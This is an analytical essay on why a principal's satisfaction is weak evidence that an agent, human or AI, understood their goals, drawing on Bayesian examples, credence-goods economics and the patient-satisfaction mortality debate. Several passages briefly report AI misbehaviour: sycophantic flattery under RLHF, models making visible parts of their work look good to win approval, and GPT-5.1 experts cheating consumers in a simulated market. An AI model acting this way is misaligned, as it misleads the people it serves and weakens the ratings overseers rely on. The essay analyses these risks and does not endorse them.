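# Principal satisfaction as a misleading signal of whether an agent understood their goals

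## What does it mean to judge an agent by its principal's satisfaction?

In economics, a principal is a person or body that hands over a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. Principals commonly judge agents by how pleased they are with the result. For example, patients rate doctors, students rate lecturers, and people who use AI systems press a thumbs-up button or just accept the work. Satisfaction is how pleased the principal is when asked, and approval is that satisfaction expressed as a signal that others can use. Whether the agent understood what the principal wanted is a separate question.

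### A booking that pleased

A woman asks an assistant to book three nights in Lisbon for herself and her father, in a central hotel for under 600 euros. The assistant concludes that she is going for the sights and books a hotel at the top of the old town. She cares most about spending the evenings with her father, who has bad knees. He finds the hill too much and stays in his room after dinner. She attributes this to his age, loves the view from the terrace and gives the assistant five stars. She never learns that a hotel on flat ground by the river had rooms at the same price, and that he would have gone out with her if they had stayed there.

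A traveler asked an agent for a flight, specifying the city, price and departure time. She wanted her evenings free but didn't say so, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. What was good for her was different from both, since she had slept badly for a month and the dawn flight she requested and got left her exhausted for a week. Her five-star rating recorded a fourth thing, how pleased she was.

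The hotel is an example of a misread goal, which means that the agent was wrong about what the principal wants or values (alignment researchers also call this a value-inference error). It is also a hidden error, because she did not recognise it when she gave her judgment. With the flight, the assistant understood her and gave her what she asked for, but this left her worse off, so the flight is not an example of a misread goal.

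A principal's satisfaction can diverge from their welfare or from their goals. There is a welfare gap when the principal is pleased with a result that makes their life worse, as with the flight, and a goal gap when they are pleased even though the agent missed what they wanted, as with the hotel. Either gap can occur without the other. For example, an assistant might misread its principal but happen to pick a hotel that did her more good than the one she would have chosen.

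Travel planning is a popular test for AI agents, so there is some measure of how often they infer what a person wants from what they ask for. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI agents on 800 planning tasks using an invented database of flights, hotels and attractions. Most tasks specified one or more types of traveller, such as an elderly person or a family with children, and each type had a fixed list of facilities that the agent had to provide for without being asked. GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15, met these unstated needs on 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, compared with at least 86.7% on every other dimension. A fixed list of facilities only roughly represents what a person wants, and no traveller rated the plans, so the result is evidence of how often agents miss an unstated want, but not of whether anybody would have minded.

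*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), another travel benchmark, defines implicit preferences as things the user knows and the assistant cannot learn without asking, which treats the goal as already complete in the traveller's mind. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with eight travellers and nine professional travel agents, found instead that wants emerge, change and conflict during planning. The professionals probed for these wants and pointed out conflicts. The AI tools the travellers tried, which dated from the summer of 2024, produced itineraries too quickly and responded only to stated needs. The sample is small and the tools are old, but the finding about travellers does not depend on the tools. If it holds, an agent can misread a goal simply by treating the first version of it as final.

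### Why theories of well-being leave room for the satisfied and badly served

None of the main theories of well-being, the philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the person living it, implies that being well served is the same as being pleased. If it were, there would be no welfare gap. The usual division of these theories into three kinds comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), whose wording *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* reproduces.

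Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Delight at a hotel terrace on Sunday evening is one pleasure among many, and the week of exhaustion counts against it.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they desire, and people can be wrong about whether they have got it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry illustrates this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give its user the experience of writing a great novel. The user would be thrilled, but their desire to write a great novel would remain unfulfilled because they hadn't written one. The entry also describes an orphan raised from the earliest age to be a monk, who may stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives, though one of them might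 have been better for him. Cases like his lead some desire theorists to define the best life as the one a person would desire if fully informed.

Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people regardless of whether they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. Evenings with an ageing father would plausibly be on the list, and she missed out on them, whatever she felt about the view.

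Positive psychology comes closest to equating welfare with satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers in the field seem to assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. But that is contentment with a life, and a person can be contented with a hotel booking that makes her life go slightly worse.

### From one gap to the other

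Most of the evidence on satisfaction concerns welfare or a proxy for it. Researchers compare patients' ratings with their health, or students' ratings with what they later know. For AI systems, the question is whether we could tell from a principal's approval that an agent had misunderstood their goals. Applying the evidence to this question requires several assumptions, some safer than others.

If a clinic's most satisfied patients recover no better than the others, treating this as evidence of a goal gap requires two assumptions. The first is that the patients wanted to recover more than they wanted whatever pleased them. This is usually reasonable, though a patient who came for reassurance and got it has had his goal met. The second is that the shortfall in recovery resembles a misunderstanding. But a doctor may understand that the patient wants to recover and still prescribe the wrong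 drug out of ignorance, or simply not care.

The most doubtful assumption is that whatever hid the bad outcome would hide a misread goal equally well. People generally know more about their own wishes than about medicine. A patient who cannot spot a wrong dose may notice at once that the doctor is treating the wrong complaint, and the woman in Lisbon might have caught the mistake by asking why the assistant chose a hotel on a hill. So studies of the welfare gap may overstate the goal gap. They transfer best when the principal's goal concerns consequences the principal cannot observe, because knowing one's own wishes does not help there. Extending the findings from human agents to AI systems also requires separate evidence.

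If well-being consists in fulfilled desires, misreading a goal reduces the principal's welfare whenever it leaves a desire unfulfilled, so much of the goal gap is also part of the welfare gap. A hedonist would count the same mistake as a loss only if it deprived the principal of pleasure or caused them pain.

### What the buyer can see

How long an error stays hidden depends on what the principal can inspect. Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by looking before the purchase, from experience goods, which the buyer judges by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes and wine as examples. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, which the buyer cannot judge reliably even after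 receiving them.

A stranger who takes a taxi across a city knows that he has arrived, but he cannot be sure that the driver took the shortest route. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses this example and attributes the difficulty to how little the customer observes afterwards. He can see that his car runs again, but not whether the mechanic replaced an engine that needed only an adjustment. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. The comparison is suggestive at best, since doctors may also differ from other people in health and habits. But it fits the paper's remark that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may face no credence problem, which means that whether something is a credence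 good depends on who is buying it.

Most purchases have more than one kind of attribute. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends applying the terms "search" and "experience" to attributes instead of whole goods, and the Lisbon hotel shows why this helps. The woman could see the price before she booked, but she learned about the mattress on the first night. Whether some other hotel would have given her the evenings is a credence attribute, because she can't judge it without knowing how a different trip would have gone. Her five-star rating is decent evidence about the mattress but poor evidence about whether the assistant understood why she was going.

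Credence goods also make it hard for buyers to keep sellers honest by choosing among them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played both sides of such a market. Each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and a solution is worth 10. An expert can apply a treatment that costs 6 and solves either problem, or one that costs 2 and solves only the small one. If nothing constrains self-interested experts, theory predicts that they always apply the cheap treatment and charge 3, which leaves the consumer with 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 on average. If consumers can verify which treatment they received, competition should lead experts to treat honestly at prices of 3 and 7. The average price is then 5, which leaves the consumer with 10 − 5 = 5. In simulations over 16 rounds, experts kept cheating unless their instructions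 included concern for others. Letting consumers recognise experts they had dealt with before made no consistent difference to welfare, and verification did not bring the predicted gain.

The economists' typical expert knows what the customer needs and exploits that knowledge, whereas the travel assistant in the Lisbon case is honest but doesn't know this. A warranty gives a dishonest expert a reason to deliver, but it doesn't help an honest agent learn what the customer wants.

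*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how users' judgments of an agent's work change when they see more of the result. Nine AI models carried out web tasks for simulated users who phrased the requests in their own words. Some tasks, such as booking a stay or sending an email, took place on replicas of real sites, and the user judged these at delivery and again after seeing what had changed on the site. Of 800 runs that failed an automatic check, users judged 56% done at delivery and 27% after the second look. The drop overstates the amount of hidden error, because some users had asked the agent to stop before the final step and the check counted the stop as a failure. The users were also language models, whose satisfaction is at best a proxy for a person's. The ratings still carried some information about performance. On travel tasks, mean completion fell from 0.73 with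 the plain instruction to 0.45 when a simulated older user made the request, and the mean rating fell from 3.65 to 2.74 out of 5.

### When the agent is an AI system

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do". The Lisbon assistant meets this definition because it was trying to give the woman what she wanted, though it was mistaken about what that was. An assistant that chose the hilltop hotel for the commission would not meet it, but she might have given that assistant five stars too. Intent alignment is appealing partly because of the idea that principals can correct a well-meaning system's mistakes, but they can do so only if they notice them.

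Developers also train models on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce outputs that people, or a second model of people's judgments, rate highly. One worry about systems trained this way is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. A sycophantic assistant may still understand the user. It might recognise that the dawn flight is a bad idea and compliment the woman on her efficiency anyway. But flattery can raise her satisfaction without improving the assistant's understanding of her goals, which makes her five-star rating harder to interpret.

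Users can miss errors even in technical work. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, includes a case in which a user wanted to understand one step of a calculation. The assistant's program passed and its worked answer was correct, but its explanation of that step was wrong. A learner who sees the correct answer has good reason to be satisfied and may not notice the faulty explanation.

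People already rely on AI systems for work they cannot judge. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how Reddit users treat legal advice from AI systems. A minority verified the advice by comparing several models' answers, and some asked other users to review it before acting. Others acted on it only because it read like a lawyer's advice and reassured them emotionally.

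A senior lawyer can read a junior's draft and find the mistake, but a client who knows less than the agent can only pay for another expert, ask a second AI system that may share the first one's blind spots, or wait for consequences that may never be traceable to the advice. As AI systems come to know more than the people they work for, more of their work becomes a credence good, and more principals end up in the client's position. These principals can always say whether they are pleased. But the more often agents please principals they have misread, the weaker that satisfaction is as evidence that the agent understood them.

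## How much should approval change our estimate that the agent understood?

Approval is evidence of understanding only if principals approve more often when the agent understood them than when it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into a number. In words, the chance that an agent who won approval had misread the goal is the share of all approvals that go to agents who misread it. Write M for a misread goal, U for an understood one and A for approval. Then

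P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | U) × P(U)]

Here P(M) is the prior, the chance before any rating that the agent misread the goal, and P(A | M) is the chance of approval if it did.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that the agent misread the goal, after an approval, are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(A | M) / P(A | U). This ratio compares the probability of approval if the agent misread the goal with the probability if it understood. Approval lowers the odds of a misread goal if the ratio is below 1, raises them if it is above 1, and leaves them unchanged if it equals 1.

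### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose an assistant books one hotel for a group of friends who all want the same thing from their trip. The numbers here are invented to show how the rule works. There is an 80% chance that the assistant understood the friends, a 10% chance that it misread them and the error is hidden, and a 10% chance that it misread them and the error is visible. If it understood them, each friend approves with probability 90%, since some people complain about anything. The probability is also 90% if the error is hidden, because a friend who can't see an error reacts as if there were none. If the error is visible, the probability is 30%. Anyone who doesn't approve complains.

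If the assistant misread the goal, the chance that a given friend approves is halfway between 90% and 30%, which is 60%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6 / 0.9, or 2/3. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 2/3 gives 1 to 6. One approval lowers the chance of a misread goal from 20% to about 14%.

A complaint is four times as likely if the assistant misread the goal (40%) as if it understood (10%). A complaint therefore raises the odds of a misread goal from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a rise in probability from 20% to 50%.

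Now let ten friends approve. Their approvals are independent in the sense that, given what the assistant did and whether any error shows, one friend's verdict has no influence on another's. Each possibility keeps its prior chance multiplied by the chance of ten approvals in a row:

- understood: 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.279
- hidden error: 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035
- visible error: 0.1 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000006

The chance of a misread goal is now 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.279), or about 11%. Ten approvals have practically ruled out a visible error, but they don't help distinguish a hidden error from understanding, because each approval multiplies the probability of both by 0.9. A hidden error is still one eighth as likely as understanding, as it was at the start. The estimate therefore can't fall below 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11.1%, however many more friends approve.

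This floor depends on the share of errors that are hidden. It would be about 2% if one error in ten were hidden and about 18% if nine in ten were. Anyone deciding how far to trust a long run of good ratings therefore needs to estimate that share from other evidence, because hidden errors and understanding produce the same ratings.

Some hidden errors may please people more than understanding does. In Lisbon, the assistant chose a hotel with a terrace because it thought the woman was going for the sights, while the hotel by the river might have had no view. If hidden errors win approval 95% of the time and everything else stays the same, the chance of a misread goal falls from 20% to 13% after three approvals, because these rule out most visible errors. From the fourth approval onwards it rises, because the main possibilities left are understanding and a hidden error, and each approval favours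 the hidden error by 0.95 to 0.90. The chance reaches about 18% after ten approvals and slightly more than 20% after thirteen.

So approval can lower our estimate that the agent understood, even when every rater is honest. This happens if work with a hidden error pleases raters even slightly more than correct work does. Training on approval may cause this, because a model whose evaluators see only part of its work can gain by making that part look good.

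### Raters who miss the same thing

Ten approvals changed the estimate so little because an error hidden from one friend was hidden from all of them. Suppose instead that each friend has a separate 50% chance of being able to spot the error, perhaps because one has bad knees, another has stayed in the district before and a third planned the evenings. If the assistant misread the goal, each friend approves with probability 60%, independently of the others. Ten approvals then reduce the chance that the assistant misread the goal to 0.4%.

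| Approvals | Shared blind spot, hidden errors please 90% | Shared blind spot, hidden errors please 95% | Separate blind spots, hidden errors please 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.8% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 13.2% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 17.7% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 11.1% | 26.9% | under 0.1% |

The columns barely differ after one approval, so a principal can't tell from a single rating which of these situations they are in. After ten approvals, the columns differ by a factor of more than forty. Adding raters helps if they can see different things. The woman in Lisbon would have learned nothing about her evenings by asking ten more people who loved the terrace, but she might have learned about them from her father.

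*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through the same problem for police line-ups. By its figures, a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. The paper assumes that one line-up in a hundred is biased, for instance because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks just short of 95% with three unanimous witnesses. It falls with each further witness who agrees, because a long unanimous run is so unlikely in a fair line-up that it becomes evidence of bias.

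Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges that unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit him. The Talmud's explanation is that the court must postpone the sentence in the hope of finding new points for the defence, so the statistical justification is modern. The calculation assumes that the bias affects every witness, but they acknowledge that the police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and not for others.

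The line-up differs from the hotel case because a biased line-up is equally likely whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, whereas a hidden error can occur only if the agent misread the goal. As unanimous identifications accumulate, the estimate of guilt eventually returns to the even odds it began with. In the hotel case, if hidden errors win approval more often than understanding does, enough approvals push the estimate that the agent understood below its starting point, eventually making it almost certain that the agent misread the goal.

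People may not adjust for any of this. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023) points out that a Bayesian should not change their opinion in response to evidence that favours one side regardless of the truth. It models people who discard weak evidence because they can process only a limited amount. When the signs for a belief are strong and rare, and the signs against it are weak and frequent, they end up with mostly favourable evidence whether or not the belief is true. This is a theoretical result, but it fits the trip to Lisbon well. The view was a strong sign that the booking had gone well. Her father stayed in after dinner on three nights, which was a weak but repeated sign that it had not, and she put it down to his age.

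### Why a complaint can carry more information than praise

In the example with the 90% figure, one complaint moved the estimate by 30 percentage points and one approval by less than 6, because approval was much more likely to begin with. Before a given friend answers, the chance of approval is 84% and the chance of a complaint is 16%. The estimates after each response, weighted by these chances, must average out to the prior: 0.84 × 14.3% + 0.16 × 50% = 20%. If nearly everyone approves, approval is roughly what we expected and can't move the estimate far.

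The asymmetry reverses when the audience is harder to please. Suppose friends approve only 30% of the time when the assistant understood the goal or they can't see its error, and 5% when they can see the error. One approval lowers the chance of a misread goal from 20% to about 13%, while one complaint raises it only to about 23%. Complaints are more informative than praise when praise is the normal response, as it is for many services.

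Like approval, a complaint can only be about something the principal noticed. In the original example, the chance of a hidden error falls from 10% to about 6% after a complaint, because a visible error has become the more likely explanation. If two other friends then approve, the chance of a misread goal drops from 50% to 18%. Approval is most useful when there is reason to suspect an error that the raters would see.

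The example also assumes that everyone either approves or complains, but most people who use a service do neither. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 62,557 of them as failures of some kind. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user did, and the remaining 9% were mixed. If we assume that nobody complained in a conversation that went well, a user's silence lowers the chance that the conversation had failed only slightly, from 63% to 57%.

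A failure that is invisible in the transcript may have been obvious to the user, so these figures don't measure how often users missed errors. The most common pattern was the user abruptly leaving, and many of those users probably left because they had noticed the failure. Another very common pattern is closer to a misread goal. The model pursued a different aim from the user's, but its answer was plausible enough that neither remarked on it. The labels are also uncertain, because the annotating models worked from lists of signals and no user confirmed the labels. The invisible share was 50% in conversations with more than one user message, where users had more opportunity to object.

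Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is little evidence about users' behavior, because each test was a single exchange with no user there to react to the new answer.

### When clients have a reason to stay quiet

So far the raters have reported every error they could see. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Canice Prendergast, 2003) studies what happens when they have a reason not to. In its model, an official decides whether to grant a client a benefit, and granting it is right half the time. The official's information is correct with probability q, which is higher if she makes an effort. The client knows the right decision, but the agency that employs the official can find out only through a costly investigation. It penalises her if it discovers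 a mistake.

If clients want the right decision, they complain about every error and only about errors. Oversight is then simple, because the agency only has to investigate complaints.

But many clients want the benefit whether or not they are entitled to it. They complain when the official wrongly denies it, but not when she wrongly grants it. A proportion 1 − q of the unchallenged grants are then mistakes, and nobody alerts the agency to them.

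The official can see this too. Suppose that her information is right 80% of the time and she believes that a claim should fail. If she refuses it, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong and will be penalized after the client complains and the agency investigates. If she grants it, there is an 80% chance that she is wrong, but the client won't complain, so she will be penalized only if the agency investigates anyway. Under one of Prendergast's assumptions about costs, the agency would ideally investigate unchallenged grants at a rate equal to the chance that an honest grant is wrong, here 20%. Her chance of a penalty is then 80% × 20% = 16%, so giving in is safer than being honest. More generally, if her information is right with probability q, then with these costs her chance of a penalty is 1 − q for refusing and q(1 − q) for granting, so granting is safer unless she is never wrong.

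If the agency still wants her to make an effort, it does best to ignore some legitimate complaints and investigate more cases in which nobody complained. Under the same assumption about costs, it investigates more often in total and corrects fewer mistakes.

Prendergast's evidence comes from the Los Angeles police, who began investigating all complaints against officers more seriously in 1998. Complaints rose sharply, and the department suspended or fired over 10% of its officers in the years that followed, compared with less than 0.05% a year before. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half. Prendergast interprets this as officers giving in to suspects to avoid complaints. The timing fits, but a before-and-after comparison in one city can't exclude other causes. He also notes that only the client can complain in his model, whereas a crime victim may well object if the police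 fail to make an arrest. The model applies best where the people who lose from a mistake don't know about it or aren't organised enough to protest.

How much of this carries over depends on who gives the rating. *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) concludes that consumer feedback improves decisions when consumers want what the principal wants, and can reduce welfare when they don't. A shop that judges its refund assistant by customer ratings faces this conflict of interest fully, because customers who receive refunds they weren't owed have no reason to report it. The woman in Lisbon has no such conflict, since she is the principal and would gladly have reported the mistake. But Prendergast's finding that feedback from clients like her improves decisions also requires that they know what the right decision was, and she didn't. She kept silent for a different reason than the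 suspect or the shopper, but in all three cases the error is counted as satisfaction.

### Ratings and expectations

A principal can also fail to complain about a visible error because they expected no better. The standard account of this in consumer research is Richard Oliver's *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), which treats satisfaction as depending on what people expected and on how much better or worse the result was, a difference called disconfirmation. The paper reports support from a field study of a flu inoculation. On this account, someone who expected a bad hotel can give a mediocre one five stars.

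Low expectations don't always produce high ratings, though, because expectation enters the account twice. Let E be the expectation and R the result as the person perceives it. The simplest formula of this kind is

satisfaction = a × E + b × (R − E) = b × R + (a − b) × E

where a is the pull of the expectation itself and b is the weight of the surprise. Lower expectations raise the rating only if b is larger than a. When a is larger, people see roughly what they expected to see, and a good reputation lifts the rating. Psychologists call these two effects contrast and assimilation. There is also a difference between exceeding a low expectation and merely meeting it. As TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* notes, someone who expects bad service and gets it is unlikely to be satisfied.

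Experiments with AI assistants have found both contrast and assimilation. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) found contrast. Participants planned a trip with what they believed was a chatbot, but a trained human wrote the replies without knowing how the researchers had described the bot to each participant. People who had heard that it was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager rated its usability at 4.02 out of 5, against 3.58 for those who had heard that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd executive. The first group was also more willing to go on using it (4.25 against 3.42). *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found assimilation. Its 162 participants worked with real language models, which the researchers described as better than they were, worse than they were, or accurately. The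 gap in impressions narrowed over three tasks, but people who had heard the flattering description still thought more of the model. The descriptions made no difference to how well participants did the tasks.

The studies disagree about the direction of the effect, and they differ in too many ways to show why. But they agree that a description people read beforehand changed ratings even though the service stayed the same, which matters more for interpreting a rating. The size of such effects in ordinary use is less clear. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) studied people searching for information with a chatbot. Users whose expectations were exceeded more often were more satisfied with the session, but the rank correlation was only 0.17.

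What people regard as good service also varies widely from place to place. Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries*, asked 18,312 patients to rate a short description of plainly poor care. Everyone judged the same fictional doctor, so differences in the ratings can't be due to differences in the care. Overall, 16.1% called the care fair or better, with national figures ranging from 6.3% in the United Kingdom to 41.1% in South Korea. About 8% rated it good or better, compared with 53% in *Expectations of healthcare quality*, an earlier internet survey of 17,996 people in 12 low- and middle-income countries that also described poor care. The two surveys used different descriptions and covered different countries, so the gap doesn't show that standards have risen and may mainly reflect the wording.

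In the hotel example, undemanding friends would approve of more visible errors. If they approved of them 60% of the time instead of 30%, one approval would lower the chance of a misread goal from 20% to only about 17%. Approval from an easily pleased principal is therefore weaker evidence even about visible errors, so the same five-star rating from two people can justify different conclusions about the agent.

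## Do satisfied patients get better or worse care?

Patients can usually tell whether a doctor was attentive and ran on time, but not whether the diagnosis was right. Their ratings therefore offer a large-scale test of how much approval reveals about work that the principal can only partly inspect. The ratings also affect payments to hospitals. In fiscal year 2014, patient surveys made up 30% of a hospital's score in a performance-based payment scheme under Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans, according to *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients' Care Experiences?* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2015). Most questions in these surveys, which belong to the CAHPS (Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems) family, concern specific experiences, such as how often a doctor listened carefully. Anhang Price and her co-authors are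 not neutral in the dispute that follows, because they helped to develop the surveys.

### A study that linked satisfaction with death

The dispute began when *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reported that the most satisfied patients in a US sample were more likely to die than the least satisfied. The study included 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor or visited a clinic in the past year. Its data came from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which interviews a representative sample of Americans repeatedly over two years.

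Participants answered five questions in their first year. Four were about how often their doctors and other clinicians had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect for what they had to say and spent enough time with them. For the fifth, they rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the answers into one score and divided participants into quarters, from least to most satisfied. They then compared the care each quarter used in the second year. They also had death records up to the end of 2006 for 36,428 participants. Follow-up averaged 3.9 years, during which 1,396 of these participants died.

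The results below compare the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, sex, income, insurance, smoking, chronic disease, self-rated health, previous use of care and other factors.

| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter, compared with least satisfied | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of any emergency visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
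| Odds of any hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total health spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

Only the most satisfied quarter of patients had clearly higher mortality. The two middle quarters had risks 8% and 2% above the least satisfied quarter, differences that chance could easily explain. Excluding people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases raised the excess risk in the top quarter to 44%.

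Fenton and colleagues suggested that unnecessary care might be responsible. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, and they are pleased when a doctor agrees. But tests can lead to further treatment, which carries some risk. Fenton's team cited earlier work on Medicare patients with chronic illnesses, which found that regions with more intensive care had higher mortality and no better quality, although patients there were more satisfied with some aspects of their care. The team also acknowledged that satisfaction might be a sign of illness, because sick people who depend heavily on their doctors may appreciate them more.

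### What the critics found in the same data

Ron Hays, another of the survey's developers, set out his objections in a talk, *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (2015). He had also worked on a reanalysis, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015), which used the same survey years and statistical method.

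Hays counted only 21% of 1,287 deaths as preventable by medical care. A better doctor cannot save someone with end-stage pancreatic cancer, so if satisfied patients die more often of such causes, the reason probably lies in the patients. Xu and colleagues therefore analyzed preventable and non-preventable deaths separately. They compared the most and least satisfied quarters of patients by hazard ratio, which is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another over the same period. The ratio was 1.26 for deaths that care could not have prevented, which was statistically significant, and 1.23 for preventable deaths, which was not.

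These two ratios are almost identical. The second failed to reach significance largely because it rests on about 270 deaths, so the split doesn't show that satisfaction is harmless where care makes a difference. It does weaken the theory of unnecessary care, because an equally strong association with unpreventable deaths seems to reflect which patients are satisfied. But this isn't decisive, because the split depends on whether good care could have prevented a death, and a death caused by overtreatment might fall in either group.

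The timing also fits poorly. More than half of the deaths came over two years after the patient had answered the survey, but within a year of the survey, over half of the people in the top quarter for satisfaction had dropped into a lower one. If pleasing but harmful care did damage year after year, people in the top quarter both times should have had the worst outcomes. Their hazard ratio, compared with people in the bottom quarter both times, was 1.09, which chance could easily explain. There were far fewer of these people, so the estimate is rough.

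Of the five questions, only the one about time was significantly associated with mortality. Patients who said that clinicians always spent enough time with them had a 17% higher death rate than other patients. Doctors plausibly spend more time with seriously ill patients, which would explain the difference without any harmful treatment. One significant result in five tests is also weak evidence.

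Hays also argued that the effect was implausibly large, because it implied that a good experience of care was more dangerous than a major chronic disease. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison includes only the risk from chronic disease that remains after the analysis adjusts for self-rated health, prescriptions and hospital stays, which account for much of the harm. In the original team's later study, an additional chronic condition carried no extra risk of death after adjustment for all of these.

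### The original team's reply

Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) returned to the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, using data on 92,952 adults from the 2000 to 2015 surveys. Fenton was again a co-author. They counted only deaths during each person's two years in the survey, 907 in total, which largely answers the objection about timing.

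They adjusted for differences between patients in three stages. With age, sex, income, education and similar characteristics held constant, satisfaction had no association with mortality. The odds of death in the top quarter were 0.91 times those in the bottom quarter, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.14. The team then added self-rated health and scores for physical and mental health. The second, third and top quarters now had odds of 1.28, 1.43 and 1.57 times those of the bottom quarter. Smoking, chronic conditions, prescriptions, spending and visits made almost no further difference, and the figure for the top quarter became 1.59. (The paper's abstract calls these hazard ratios, but they are odds ratios. With only 1% of participants dying, the two are nearly the same.)

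Jerant and colleagues argued against the suggestion that satisfied patients had died more often simply because they were sicker. If illness explained the association between satisfaction and death, adjusting for health should have weakened it, but the association appeared only after they adjusted. Satisfied patients also rated their own health better. In the raw data, 25.5% of the most satisfied quarter rated their health as excellent, compared with 17.0% of everyone else. Healthier patients should have died less often, but the satisfied patients did not.

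The association held only for women. Women generally had about half men's odds of dying, but this advantage disappeared among the most satisfied patients. The researchers called for caution because they had not predicted this result and it was the only significant one among several subgroup comparisons. They speculated that women use more care and are therefore more exposed to unnecessary treatment. The same pattern could also appear if women and men answer questions about their health or their doctors differently.

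### How a cheerful outlook could produce the result

The reply assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied patients mean the same thing when they describe their own health. But some people view most things favourably, including their doctors and their own health. Fenton and colleagues allowed for something like this when they wrote that patients may have a basic tendency to be more or less satisfied, whatever the doctor does.

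Suppose 4,000 patients all get the same care. Half are healthy, with a 1% chance of dying, and half are frail, with a 5% chance. Half of each group are cheerful and satisfied with their doctor, and the other half are gloomy and dissatisfied. When asked about their health, all the cheerful healthy people say it is good, and all the gloomy frail people say it is poor. Half of the cheerful frail people and half of the gloomy healthy people say it is good, and the rest say it is poor.

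| What patients say about their health | Deaths among satisfied patients | Deaths among dissatisfied patients |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 5 of 500 (1.0%) |
| Poor | 25 of 500 (5.0%) | 55 of 1,500 (3.7%) |
| All patients | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |

In this example, satisfied and dissatisfied patients are equally likely to die overall. But among people who describe their health in the same way, the satisfied die more often, because more of them are frail people who describe their health as better than it is. Jerant and colleagues found the same pattern, with no association at first and a clear one after adjustment for self-reported health. Adjusting for more information would remove the association only if that information captured the frailty these patients didn't report. The example doesn't prove that this happened in the real survey, but it shows that confounding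 by illness can produce an association that appears only after adjustment.

People's ratings of their health and their care do seem to be linked. Hung, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, analysed 10,157 adults from the 2010–2011 round of the same survey. People who called their health excellent had about six times the odds of being satisfied a year later as people who called it fair or poor. Good health might make patients easier to please, or a patient's general outlook might affect both answers. High spending in the first year also predicted satisfaction in the second, with about three times the odds. Fenton and colleagues had measured satisfaction first and spending afterwards, so the order of measurement doesn't show which leads to the other.

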